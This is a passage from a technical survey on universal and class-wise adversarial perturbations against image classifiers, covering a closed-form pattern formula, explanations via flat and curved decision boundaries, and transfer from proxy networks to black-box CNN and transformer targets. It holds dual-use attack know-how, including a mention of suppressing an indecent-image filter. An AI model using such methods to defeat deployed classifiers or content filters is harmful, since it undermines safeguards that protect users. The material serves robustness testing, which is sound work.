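Zhang and colleagues tested each of these choices on CIFAR-100, with five chosen classes and a budget of 10/255. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points. Accuracy started at 65.2% on the chosen classes and 70.4% on the others.

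| Images used to compute the pattern | Chosen 5 classes | Other 95 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen classes only | 63.2 | 53.7 |
| All classes, random batches | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| All classes, half-and-half batches | 48.8 | 17.3 |

With random batches, images of the 95 other classes outnumber those of the targeted classes by 19 to 1, and the pattern has almost no effect. Drawing half of each batch from the targeted classes corrects the imbalance. The pattern only partly spares the other classes, though, because it still lowers their accuracy by 17 points, which the classifier's owner would surely notice.

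On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 15/255, success depended heavily on the group of classes targeted. A pattern against three classes of aircraft lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by 78.7 points on those classes and 16.1 points on all others. A pattern against three classes of space objects barely discriminated, lowering VGG-16's accuracy by 20.0 points on the targeted classes and 18.5 points on the rest.

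The same team measured how many images the method needs. With 100 training images per class, less than a tenth of the full set, the aircraft pattern for ResNet-50 lowered accuracy on aircraft by 52.0 points, compared with 65.3 with the full set. A plain class-wise pattern might need fewer images because it doesn't have to preserve accuracy on other classes.

A stricter variant, which Weng and colleagues describe as double-targeted, changes the predicted label of images in one class s to another class t and leaves predictions for all other images unchanged. It combines the two ideas above, with a margin loss that replaces label s with label t and a cross-entropy term for the other images.

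### A formula that needs no images

Gupta and colleagues skip the optimisation. They start from a linear classifier, which gives each class i the score z_i = w_i · x + b_i, where w_i contains one weight for each pixel value. Adding δ to the image x changes the score difference z_c − z_j between classes c and j by (w_c − w_j) · δ. This change does not depend on x, so it is the same for every image.

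If no value of δ may exceed ε, the lead over class j shrinks most when every value has the full size ε and the sign of w_j − w_c. The best rival j differs from image to image. To get one pattern for the whole class, Gupta and colleagues replace the rival's weights with the average over all K − 1 other classes:

δ_c = ε · sign( (1/(K−1)) Σ_{j≠c} w_j − w_c )

A classifier with three inputs and three classes shows the arithmetic. Let the weights be w₁ = (2, −1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1, 1) and w₃ = (−1, 0, 2), with no constants b, and let ε = 0.5. The average of w₂ and w₃ is (−0.5, 0.5, 1.5). Subtracting w₁ gives (−2.5, 1.5, 1.5), whose signs are (−, +, +), so

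δ₁ = (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5)

Adding δ₁ lowers the score of class 1 by 1.5 and raises the scores of classes 2 and 3 by 1.0 and 1.5. Class 1 therefore loses 2.5 of its lead over class 2 and 3.0 of its lead over class 3, for every possible input. Two inputs show what this means for the label:

- The input (1, 0.2, 0.1) has the scores 1.8, 0.3 and −0.8. With δ₁ they become 0.3, 1.3 and 0.7, and the label changes to class 2.
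- The input (2, 0, 0) has the scores 4, 0 and −2. With δ₁ they become 2.5, 1 and −0.5, and the label stays the same, because the lead over class 2 was 4.

The same vector therefore works on every input in the class except those that the classifier assigns to the class by a wide margin. Averaging does not make the vector less effective in this small example, because δ₁ is the best vector against class 2 alone and also against class 3 alone. With a thousand classes, the best vectors against each class will rarely all be the same.

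A deep network is not linear because it applies nonlinear functions between its layers, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Gupta and colleagues copy the network with the same weights but leave out these functions and replace each step that takes the maximum of several values with one that takes their average. The copy is then a chain of multiplications, equivalent to a single matrix U with one row per class. These rows replace w₁ to w_K in the formula. Each row is the gradient of that class's score in the linear copy, and computing it this way is faster than multiplying the layers together. The procedure needs no images and no settings apart from ε, and it finishes within seconds.

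### How well the formula works

At ε = 10/255 on ImageNet, the patterns changed the label of 51.7% of images on VGG-F, 47.3% on CaffeNet, 46.0% on VGG-16, 43.6% on ResNet-18 and 33.8% on ResNet-50. Random noise changed the label of 8% to 10%. These rates are for the networks whose weights were used to compute the patterns. The patterns also had some effect on other networks.

The formula is far from the strongest attack at this budget. On VGG-16, the optimisation method of Zhang and colleagues produced one pattern for all classes with a fooling rate of 93.7%, about twice the formula's rate. A tester who has suitable images should therefore use optimisation. The formula is more useful as a quick first check. If it already changes a third of the proxy's labels, the proxy has weaknesses that whole classes share.

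Gupta and colleagues also measured how much each simplification reduces the fooling rate. They began with a per-image attack that treats the network as linear around the image, then added the two approximations in turn. The table gives the fooling rates in per cent.

| Dataset and budget | Linear around each image | With the average rival | With one linear copy for all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 76.5/255 | 97.5 | 81.5 | 87.5 |
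| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 97.5 | 83.9 | 51.8 |
| ImageNet (VGG-16), 10/255 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 46.0 |

On ImageNet, averaging over the rival classes lowers the score by three points, while using the single linear copy lowers it by fifty. Large networks therefore behave almost linearly close to any one image, but this linear behaviour differs a lot between images, and the copy captures only what is common to all of them. On MNIST, using the copy did not lower the score.

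Fooling rates vary widely between classes, which the averages don't show. On VGG-16, the rate was below 20% for 77 of the 1,000 classes and above 80% for 37. Each class has only 50 validation images, so its rate has a standard error of about 7 points, but chance cannot explain differences this large. If a test reports only the average, a classifier could appear moderately vulnerable even though the attack barely affects some classes and changes the predicted label for most images in others.

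The same classes tended to be vulnerable on different networks. A class's fooling rate differed by 11 percentage points on average between VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that some ImageNet classes are inherently harder to disguise. If that holds more widely, fooling rates on the proxy could help predict which classes will be harder to disguise on the target. However, they tested each network with perturbations computed for that network, so the comparison does not measure transfer.

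### Shared directions and flat boundaries

The reason one pattern works on many images is obvious for a linear classifier. Gupta and colleagues argue that deep networks are similar enough to linear classifiers for the same reason to apply, and they test two parts of this argument on a small MNIST network.

First, they computed a perturbation for each test digit and found that a few shared directions accounted for most of these perturbations. Random combinations of only the top five directions changed the classifier's labels for 36% of other digits. The class-wise perturbation they examined also lay mostly along the first few directions.

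They then checked whether the boundaries between classes were flat. For each pair of classes, they collected points where the network was undecided between the two and fitted a flat surface through them. The fit was very good (R² of at least 0.9) for 38 of the 81 boundaries.

An adversarially trained MNIST network failed both tests. Its per-image perturbations were spread over many more directions, and random vectors from the top five changed only 1.7% of labels. None of the 81 boundaries reached an R² of 0.9, and most had values close to zero. Gupta and colleagues infer that no single vector can have a high fooling rate on such a network. A weak result against an adversarially trained proxy may therefore be due to the network rather than a fault in the method. However, the analysis covers only one small network for digits, where the linear approximation worked unusually well.

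Evidence from other networks suggests that flat boundaries are not the full explanation. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) shows that if the boundaries are flat and the shortest ways across them all lie within a space of m dimensions, a universal pattern needs a length proportional to √m, whereas random noise needs one proportional to √d, where d is the number of pixel values. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, m is 999 and √m is about 32. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √d is about 388. But in deep networks m is typically larger than the number of classes, and the predicted lengths are greater than those of the patterns researchers actually find.

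Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the difference to curvature. Along certain directions, which many images share, the boundary bends towards the image, so a smaller step crosses it. The researchers found these directions using 100 CIFAR-10 images and the small network LeNet. Random vectors made from them changed nearly 85% of labels on new images, about as many as the original algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 images. Vectors based on the flat model did not reach such rates. A later review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), also reports that most of the energy of universal perturbations lies in these shared, strongly curved directions.

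The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that the boundary is nearly flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few. A flat surface could fit such a boundary well overall and still miss the curvature in the few directions that matter most for an attack. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have run both tests on the same network.

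In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) applied the curvature analysis to one class at a time. For each class, they found the directions in which the boundary between that class and all others curves most. Moving images along one such direction made a CIFAR-10 network classify them as frogs, regardless of their content. Another direction caused the network to misclassify frog images, as a class-wise perturbation should.

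They also found that adding or subtracting the same pattern often had much the same effect on the class score. In a linear classifier, subtracting the pattern would have the opposite effect to adding it. In the example above, subtracting δ₁ would increase the lead of class 1 over class 2 by 2.5. A tester can therefore add −δ_c to images and run them through the proxy, without querying the black-box classifier. If the fooling rate stays high, the pattern relies on curvature and the linear explanation does not apply.

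Jetley and colleagues conclude that networks are most vulnerable along the same directions they use to tell classes apart. Suppressing those directions would make a network more robust but less accurate.

### Perturbations as features of a class

That conclusion leads to the second explanation, that a universal perturbation contains features the network recognises as belonging to a class. In a 2020 study, Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing complete lists of class scores. When they added two unrelated photographs together, the sum's scores had a correlation of 0.88 with one photograph's scores and 0.19 with the other's, and the network gave the sum the first photograph's label. In 1,000 such pairs, the network gave 445 sums the label of one of their two photographs, and the higher correlation identified the right photograph 96% of the time.

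They then added a faint targeted pattern for "sea lion" to a photograph. The network's scores for the combined image correlated more strongly with its scores for the pattern alone than with its scores for the photograph alone, where the correlation was close to zero. The pattern therefore dominated the output. An untargeted universal pattern also dominated, but less clearly. Per-image perturbations did not, and their scores hardly correlated with those of the combined image.

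If photographs act only as noise added to the pattern, the choice of photographs for the optimisation should not matter. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted patterns for eight classes using ImageNet and three unrelated photograph collections. On ResNet-152, the average targeted fooling rate was 66.3% with ImageNet and between 62.5% and 65.7% with the others. Patterns computed from plain white images or random noise did worse, so the images used apparently need some of the variety of real photographs.

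This helps a tester who lacks suitable images, but only with targeted patterns. A class-wise pattern has to remove one particular label, so optimising it requires images with that label. Zhang and colleagues used the original training data for their untargeted patterns.

In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested how much a network can learn from these features. They gave each training image a random new class as its label and added a perturbation towards that class. Because the labels were random, a new network trained on these images could learn only from the perturbations. It classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly when trained with per-image perturbations, and 23.2% when trained with universal ones. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

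Universal patterns thus do contain real features of the class, but far fewer than per-image perturbations do. Computing each pattern from images of a single class raised the figure only to 23.9%. The features in universal patterns are easier to recognise, however. When magnified, the patterns show shapes such as the heads of birds or dogs, and the patches that look most like the class have the strongest effect. The patterns also keep some of their effect after a shift across the image, whereas per-image perturbations are useless after a shift of more than eight pixels.

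All of Park and colleagues' patterns were targeted, so their results apply to class-wise perturbations only indirectly. The side effects of class-wise patterns provide further evidence. In the linear example, δ₁ raises the score of class 3 by only 0.5 more than that of class 2, so few images of those two classes would change label. If deep networks behaved the same way, a pattern against violins would not change the labels of most other images. But Benz and colleagues found that optimised patterns greatly reduce accuracy on other classes, and the 53.7 points those classes lost in the CIFAR-100 experiment confirm this. This suggests that the optimisation both removes the features of class c and adds features of some other class that are strong enough to determine the label of any image.

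A tester can investigate how the perturbation for class c works by counting the new labels the proxy assigns to images of that class. If most of the images end up in one or two classes, the perturbation probably works by adding features. If the new labels are scattered among the classes that ranked second before the perturbation, it probably works by suppressing class c.

### Matching patterns to images

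The tester needs to know each image's class, but this adds little work because measuring the fooling rate already requires the target's label for the clean image. That label can also determine which pattern to use. The tester could save queries by using the proxy's label instead, but with a fidelity of 90%, one image in ten would receive the pattern for a class that the target had not assigned. Since optimised patterns also work on other classes, these mistakes might lower the fooling rate only slightly.

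An attacker who wants to suppress only one class can skip this matching and add the same pattern to every image. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a filter for indecent images.

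## How differences in architecture and size affect transfer

A class-wise perturbation is trained on the proxy, but it is useful only if it also changes the labels the target predicts. The target may be much larger than the proxy or a different kind of network.

### Gradient agreement

A perturbation raises the proxy's loss because it follows the proxy's slopes. Its effect on the target depends on how often the target's slopes have the same sign. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive this from the linear approximation behind the fast gradient sign method. Let a_i be the slope of the proxy's loss for pixel value i, and b_i the slope of the target's loss. The perturbation changes each value by ε · sign(a_i), so the target's loss rises by about

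ΔL = ε · Σ_i sign(a_i) · b_i

A tester who knew the target's own slopes could reach ε · Σ_i |b_i|, the most that the budget allows. Now suppose that all d slopes of the target have the same size m, and that the two networks agree on the sign for a share p of the pixel values. Each agreement adds εm to the loss and each disagreement subtracts it:

ΔL = ε · m · d · (p − (1 − p)) = ε · m · d · (2p − 1)

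The perturbation therefore keeps a fraction 2p − 1 of its full effect.

- At p = 0.5, the signs agree no more often than coin tosses would, and the effect is zero.
- At p = 0.55, the perturbation keeps 10%. In a 224 by 224 colour image, about 82,800 pixel values push the loss up and 67,700 push it down.
- At p = 0.8, it keeps 60%.

A perturbation with p = 0.55 has a 10% surplus of pixel values on one side. Random signs typically produce a surplus of about 0.26%, so this perturbation has almost 40 times the effect of typical random noise.

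For budgets that limit the ℓ2 norm, Demontis and colleagues show that the fraction of an attack's effect kept after transfer is the cosine of the angle between the proxy's and the target's gradients. If all components within each gradient have the same magnitude, that cosine also equals 2p − 1, where p is the fraction of components whose signs match across the two gradients. The cosines that *RobustBlack* measured between ImageNet classifiers therefore estimate roughly the same quantity.

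A class-wise perturbation is the same for every image in a class, so its average effect depends on the target's average gradient over that class. The proxy's gradients could differ from the target's on individual images and still match them on average. This follows from the linear approximation, but Demontis and colleagues tested only per-image perturbations.

One reason the formula can fail is that real slopes differ in size, and agreement matters most where the target's slopes are steep. Suppose a tenth of the pixel values have slopes ten times as large as the rest. If the networks agree on all of the steep slopes and half of the others, p is 0.55 and the perturbation keeps 53% of its effect. If they agree on only half of the steep slopes, p can still be 0.55, but the perturbation keeps just 5%.

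The gradients also change as the perturbation alters the image, so the approximation gets worse as the perturbation budget grows. This particularly affects universal perturbations, which seem to work partly through curved decision boundaries. An attack with many small steps can also reach a peak in the proxy's loss that the target's loss doesn't have.

Finally, a perturbation can raise the loss without changing the label. An image that needs 30% of the full effect to change its label will switch at p = 0.65, so it keeps its label at p = 0.55 and loses it at p = 0.8. A target with small gradients, or one that assigns its labels by a wide margin, can therefore withstand a perturbation despite good agreement. For this reason, Demontis and colleagues list the size of the target's gradients as a separate factor.

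Their main image experiment used handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained targets and proxies on separate sets of 5,900 images, without querying the targets, and used several kinds of classifier, including small neural networks. The more closely the proxy's gradient matched the target's, the closer the transferred attack came to matching the success of a direct attack on the target. The correlation was statistically significant, though telling two digits apart is much easier than sorting photographs into a thousand classes.

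### Class-wise perturbations on five networks

Gupta and colleagues provide the most direct evidence because they tested their class-wise perturbations on networks other than the one whose weights they used to compute them. The table gives fooling rates in per cent on ImageNet at ε = 10/255, with averages calculated from their figures. Random noise changed 8% to 10% of labels.

| Source of the perturbations | VGG-F | CaffeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Average on the other four |
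|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 51.74 | 36.47 | 25.17 | 22.35 | 15.63 | 24.9 |
| CaffeNet | 40.63 | 47.32 | 39.43 | 36.79 | 25.84 | 35.7 |
| VGG-16 | 44.72 | 42.68 | 46.00 | 36.08 | 23.63 | 36.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 49.40 | 41.26 | 46.85 | 43.57 | 33.34 | 42.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 46.31 | 40.78 | 48.10 | 41.08 | 33.82 | 44.1 |
| Average from the other four | 45.3 | 40.3 | 39.9 | 34.1 | 24.6 | |

ResNet-18's perturbations changed 33.34% of the labels on the larger ResNet-50, almost as many as ResNet-50's own perturbations did (33.82%). This comparison mixes three effects, so it doesn't show that a small proxy from the same family is as good as the target itself.

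Fooling rates depend partly on how resistant the target is. ResNet-50 was the least often fooled target for every source, including itself, so a transferred perturbation can match ResNet-50's own without being very effective. Perturbations from both ResNets fooled VGG-16 more often than its own did, so a network's own perturbations don't set an upper limit in these results. Gupta and colleagues used a formula that isn't designed to find the strongest perturbation, and optimisation has produced perturbations about twice as effective on VGG-16.

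Transfer also depends on the quality of the source model. ResNet-18's perturbations worked well outside their family too, reaching 49.40% on VGG-F and 46.85% on VGG-16. VGG-F's perturbations transferred poorly, reaching only 15.63% on ResNet-50, about six points above noise, and 25.17% on VGG-16, which is also a VGG model but much deeper.

The third possible factor is that ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 belong to the same family, but the evidence for it is ambiguous. ResNet-18's perturbations beat VGG-16's by 9.7 points on ResNet-50 but by an average of only 1.6 points on VGG-F and CaffeNet, which would suggest that the shared family adds about eight points. However, ResNet-18's perturbations beat CaffeNet's by 7.5 points on ResNet-50 and by an average of 8.1 points on VGG-F and VGG-16, so this comparison shows no extra advantage on ResNet-50. Five networks are too few to settle whether the shared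 family matters.

Gradient agreement also cannot fully explain the transfer rates in the table. Agreement between two networks is the same in both directions, yet VGG-F's perturbations changed 15.63% of labels on ResNet-50, while ResNet-50's changed 46.31% on VGG-F. Some of this difference must come from how well each target resists perturbations, and the formula may also have captured ResNet-50 better than VGG-F.

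All five networks, like those that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested, were pretrained on the same ImageNet photographs, and none was a proxy extracted from another. The 33.34% result shows that a smaller network can supply effective class-wise perturbations for a larger one, but it does not predict how well a ResNet-18 extracted from a ResNet-50 would work as a proxy.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

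Gupta and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and so combine neighbouring pixels first. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from all the patches at every layer.

*FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) computed universal perturbations on both kinds of network and applied each perturbation to all the other networks. The method looks for a single pattern that changes the network's last-layer features as much as possible, measured by the cosine between the features of the clean and perturbed images. The budget was again 10/255. The table gives some of the fooling rates in per cent. DeiT-Ti and DeiT-B are the smallest and largest of three transformers with the same design.

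| Source of the pattern | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | DeiT-Ti | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.44 | 56.74 | 45.76 | 25.43 | 13.83 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.15 | 96.23 | 65.16 | 25.64 | 12.65 |
| ResNet-152 | 86.05 | 84.61 | 95.48 | 27.46 | 14.44 |
| DeiT-Ti | 49.59 | 31.11 | 22.47 | 92.54 | 20.48 |
| DeiT-B | 56.72 | 37.42 | 32.70 | 36.79 | 85.58 |

The patterns from all six convolutional networks in the study changed only 12.65% to 15.13% of DeiT-B's labels, not far above the noise level in Gupta and colleagues' test. DeiT-B's own pattern changed 85.58%, so a tester who gets a similarly low result with a universal pattern from a convolutional proxy can't conclude that the target is robust.

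A transformer proxy would have given limited help against transformer targets. DeiT-Ti's pattern had a success rate of 20.48% on DeiT-B, although the two models differ only in size, and DeiT-B's pattern did slightly better on the convolutional ResNet-50 than on DeiT-Ti. No universal pattern from another network exceeded 36.79% on a transformer, so the apparent effect of mismatched architectures is partly due to transformers being harder to fool.

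Among convolutional networks, family mattered more than size. Patterns computed on VGG-16 changed more than 93% of VGG-19's labels, and vice versa, compared with 46% to 60% of the labels from the two ResNets and GoogLeNet. These patterns were computed for all classes together. Class-wise patterns would probably show the same differences because they are computed in a similar way, but it is not known whether they do.

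In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) found smaller differences on CIFAR-10. They trained a network to generate universal patterns against VGG-19, DenseNet and ResNet-101, and measured the share of perturbed images that each classifier misclassified. The pattern trained against VGG-19 caused an error rate of 61.2% on ResNet-101, which they describe as a drop of just 5.4 points from its rate on VGG-19. This comparison understates the loss from transfer, because the pattern trained against ResNet-101 itself caused an error rate of 85.1% on that network, about 24 points higher than the transferred pattern.

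The evidence for a wider range of targets comes from per-image attacks. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) trained generators on VGG-16 that produce a perturbation for each image. Each generator disrupts a single channel in one of VGG-16's middle layers. With one image sent to the target and a budget of 10/255, the best-ranked generator changed an average of 84.0% of labels on 16 convolutional networks, 25.0% on seven transformers and 53.6% on 18 networks that Nakka and Alahi class as hybrid or efficient.

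Results varied widely around the averages for the convolutional and mixed groups. The convolutional targets ranged from 49.8% for AlexNet to 97.9% for DLA, and the mixed group from 19.2% for CrossViT to 92.1% for MobileViT. The mixed group also includes ConvNeXt, a newer network that uses only convolutions, at 70.9%. The transformers were more uniform, between 18.0% and 31.6%. Knowing that a target is a transformer therefore helps predict the result much more than knowing that it is in the mixed group.

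These perturbations depend on the image, so they are only indirect evidence about universal ones. The difference may be small, though, because Nakka and Alahi noticed that earlier generators of this kind drew nearly the same pattern on every image. Four of these generators changed an average of 59.2% to 71.5% of labels on the convolutional networks and 15.5% to 18.9% on the transformers. The universal patterns of Ye and colleagues show the same divide.

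*Latent Danger Zone* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to narrow this gap with a method called JAD. JAD is based on the idea that the two kinds of network depend on some of the same regions of an image. The researchers mapped the regions that mattered most to VGG-16 and to the transformer ViT-B, merged the maps, and trained an image generator to concentrate its changes where the merged map was strongest.

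At ε = 16/255, with VGG-16 listed as the proxy, JAD succeeded on an average of 81.1% of images across three transformers, compared with 63.9% for the best earlier method. On convolutional targets, both succeeded on about 93%. But JAD's training had already used a transformer, and its attack sends candidate images to the target and keeps those that work best. Because of these advantages, the 81.1% doesn't measure transfer alone. Like NAT, JAD makes a new perturbation for each image, and nobody appears to have tested merged maps on a class-wise pattern.

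Perturbations trained on a transformer proxy can also fit that proxy too closely. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) reduces this problem by ignoring the gradients that pass through the attention mechanism and changing only some of the patches at each step. Its per-image perturbations transferred to convolutional networks as well as to other transformers. Both changes affect only how the attack computes its gradients, so a tester could also use them when optimising a universal perturbation.

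### Adversarially trained proxies and targets

How a network was trained can affect transfer more than its architecture does. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) used four small networks as proxies: the convolutional DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV2, and the transformer ViT-Tiny. The eight targets were mostly much larger and included one transformer, ViT-Base. Each network had a standard version, trained on ordinary photographs, and an adversarially trained version.

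The researchers perturbed 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two per class, using a per-image attack at ε = 16/255 without querying the targets. The attack averages gradients over darker copies of the image, which should make the perturbation less specific to one network. The table gives the targets' average accuracy in per cent, so lower accuracy under attack means better transfer. The clean averages and the losses are calculated from the results for each target.

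| Proxy | Target | Clean images | Under attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3 | 13.16 | 51.2 |
| Adversarially trained | Standard | 78.3 | 26.58 | 51.7 |
| Standard | Standard | 78.3 | 32.88 | 45.4 |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 64.3 | 48.09 | 16.2 |

The last figure matters most for a robustness test. An adversarially trained target loses only 16 points of accuracy when the proxy is a standard model, which makes the target look robust, but it loses 51 points when the proxy is an adversarially trained model of the same size.

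Adversarially trained proxies lowered accuracy by the same number of points whether or not the target was adversarially trained. Because adversarially trained targets started about 14 points lower, they lost a larger share of their original accuracy (80% against 66%) and had the lowest accuracy under attack. Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks are especially good at attacking one another, but the results support this only for the share of accuracy lost, not for the points lost.

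The defence was also mild. The researchers trained these networks to resist changes of 2/255 and then attacked them with changes eight times as large. Targets with stronger adversarial training might resist the attacks better.

Grouping the individual pairs by family shows how the two factors combine. The table gives average accuracy under attack in per cent.

| Proxy family → target family | Pairs | Standard → standard | Adv. trained → standard | Standard → adv. trained | Adv. trained → adv. trained |
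|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional → convolutional | 21 | 27.3 | 22.2 | 46.7 | 9.0 |
| Convolutional → transformer | 3 | 52.4 | 34.7 | 54.9 | 19.3 |
| Transformer → convolutional | 7 | 41.1 | 34.3 | 49.4 | 23.8 |
| Transformer → transformer | 1 | 33.9 | 39.5 | 48.3 | 6.9 |

An adversarially trained proxy was better in every row except the one with two transformers and a standard target. A standard proxy was also better for two pairs of closely related convolutional networks. Perturbations trained on standard DenseNet-121 lowered the accuracy of standard DenseNet-201 to 8.45%, compared with 11.95% for those trained on adversarially trained DenseNet-121. With EfficientNet-B0 as the proxy and the larger EfficientNet-B7 as the target, the figures were 14.35% and 22.90%. A standard proxy thus seems preferable if the tester knows the target's family and has reason to think that its owner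 used ordinary training, but testers often know neither the family nor the training method.

Awad and colleagues attribute their result to the features each kind of network uses. In a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied more on the texture of the feathers and on the background. Other networks are more likely to use features that belong to the object. This explanation is plausible, but the published evidence for it consists of a few example images. The gradient measurements in *RobustBlack* are stronger evidence because they directly show that adversarially trained networks have more similar gradients.

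Other studies also found that training divides networks into groups. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) used several proxies at once and left out one group at a time. Leaving out the standard networks hardly affected transfer to adversarially trained targets, and vice versa. Leaving out an architecture family usually hurt transfer to the other family more. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that defended systems of the same type share sensitive regions of the image, and recommends a proxy whose sensitive pixels are few and concentrated.

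The most robust proxy is not necessarily the best. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by robustness and tried one from each tenth of the ranking as a proxy. Robustness did not correlate clearly with transfer, with coefficients between −0.5 and 0.5, but a test of only ten proxies could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The test also included only defended networks, so it doesn't contradict Awad and colleagues' finding that defended networks make better proxies than standard ones.

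Class-wise perturbations, like other universal patterns, need directions that images share, and the small adversarially trained digit network that Gupta and colleagues examined had few of them. An adversarially trained proxy might therefore yield weak universal patterns even if perturbations made on it for single images transfer well. None of these studies tested that combination. A tester can check the fooling rate on the proxy before sending anything to the target.

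### Larger targets and larger proxies

In Awad and colleagues' experiment, larger standard targets were less affected by the attacks. Averaged over the four standard proxies, accuracy under attack was 17.9% for MobileNetV3-Large (5.5 million weights), 24.3% for ResNet-152 (60 million) and 51.5% for EfficientNetV2-L (119 million). Accuracy fell by 55 percentage points for the smallest of these and 33 for the largest. But the larger targets also tended to be newer and more accurate, so size may not be the cause. When both proxy and target were adversarially trained, accuracy under attack was between 9% and 16%, with no clear relation to size.

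Even so, a small proxy can greatly reduce a large target's accuracy. A perturbation trained on EfficientNet-B0, which has 5.3 million weights, lowered the accuracy of EfficientNetV2-L from 84.35% to 39.45%. Results varied widely among small proxies. Standard targets kept an average accuracy of 22.8% against perturbations trained on EfficientNet-B0 and 40.0% against those trained on MobileNetV2, another compact convolutional network. All four proxies were small, so the experiment didn't test whether a larger one would have done better.

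The results of Ye and colleagues suggest that universal patterns transfer better when trained on a deeper proxy from the same family. ResNet-152's pattern did better than ResNet-50's on six of the seven other networks: both VGG networks, GoogLeNet and all three transformers. On AlexNet, it did about one point worse.

Among the transformers, DeiT-B's pattern transferred better than DeiT-Ti's to every network other than those two. The larger networks were also harder to fool. ResNet-50's pattern changed 65.16% of ResNet-152's labels, while ResNet-152's pattern changed 84.61% of ResNet-50's. But in Gupta and colleagues' table, patterns from ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 transferred about equally well, so the advantage of size may depend on the method used to compute the pattern.

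Demontis and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite, since they found that less complex proxies transfer better on average. But they use "less complex" mainly to mean that training penalises large weights more strongly. Their two neural networks had the same two hidden layers of 50 units and differed only in that penalty. A stronger penalty gives a smoother loss that changes less when the proxy learns from a different sample of images, so the attack is less likely to end at a peak that only the proxy has. A tester can strengthen the penalty on a proxy of any size without using any queries.

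In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained proxies of three depths (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50) on public images, without using the targets' answers, and sent perturbed images to commercial image-recognition services. In object classification, results for the three depths differed by about 0.2 percentage points, no more than chance would produce. In gender classification, ResNet-50 did about two points worse than ResNet-18. Mao and colleagues conclude that simpler proxies are not necessarily better. In a separate comparison of ResNet, VGG and Inception proxies, none was consistently best.

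Their study also helps show how far per-image results carry over to universal perturbations, because one of its nine attacks was the universal method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. In object classification, this method transferred about as well as a standard per-image attack that takes many small steps. It did about seven points worse than the fast gradient sign method and five points better than DeepFool, which makes the smallest change it can. In gender classification, the many-step attack did about five points better than the universal method. A universal pattern doesn't always transfer worse than a per-image perturbation, although success rates in this study were low overall.

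A larger extracted proxy may need more answers from the target before it copies the target well, a constraint that none of these experiments had. No study appears to have varied the size of an extracted proxy and measured how well universal patterns transfer. The tester can train a small and a large proxy on the same recorded answers without additional queries, then try a few patterns from each on the target.

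## What querying adds over proxies built without the target

Collecting the target's answers can take tens of thousands of queries. A tester could avoid these queries by using public models or training a proxy independently. Most of the transfer results so far came from such proxies, but these usually had the advantage of being trained on the same classes and photographs as the target.

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, note that most published tests of transfer attacks share this advantage. They built proxies without it, then measured how much querying the target improved those proxies. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing extraction followed by universal transfer.

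### Proxies trained on separately collected photographs

Jalwana and colleagues downloaded about two million pictures of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from Flickr, Google's image search and similar services. They trained some proxies on 14 or 25 classes, such as "trailer truck", "warplane" and "koala", with about 1,000 pictures per class. They trained others only to separate one class from everything else. The targets were ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2, all trained on ImageNet itself.

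The researchers computed their perturbations with a generator, a second network that turns random noise into a pattern. They added the pattern to many images, ran the altered images through the proxy and adjusted the generator's weights to make the proxy misclassify as many of them as possible. The generator's input doesn't include the image that will carry the pattern, so each pattern is universal.

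A generator that always receives the same noise produces one fixed pattern, while one that receives varied noise has to learn a range of effective patterns. With two-class proxies, fixed patterns lowered the targets' accuracy by 14.33%, and varied ones by 20.51%. A generator with about twice as many parameters lowered it by only 10.66% with fixed patterns and 13.88% with varied ones. Jalwana and colleagues suspect that a generator trained for a single pattern fits the proxy too closely. A tester might therefore get better results by computing several patterns for each class and comparing them.

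The table shows the average drop in the targets' accuracy, in per cent, for different sets of proxies. The proxies in the last column, like the targets, were trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Proxies | 2 classes | 14 classes | 25 classes | 1,000 classes, same data as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 20.51 | – | – | – |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121 | 22.98 | – | – | – |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.63 | 40.33 | 53.89 | 57.80 |
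| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | – | 54.71 | 57.13 | 67.50 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | – | 61.02 | 58.11 | 71.93 |

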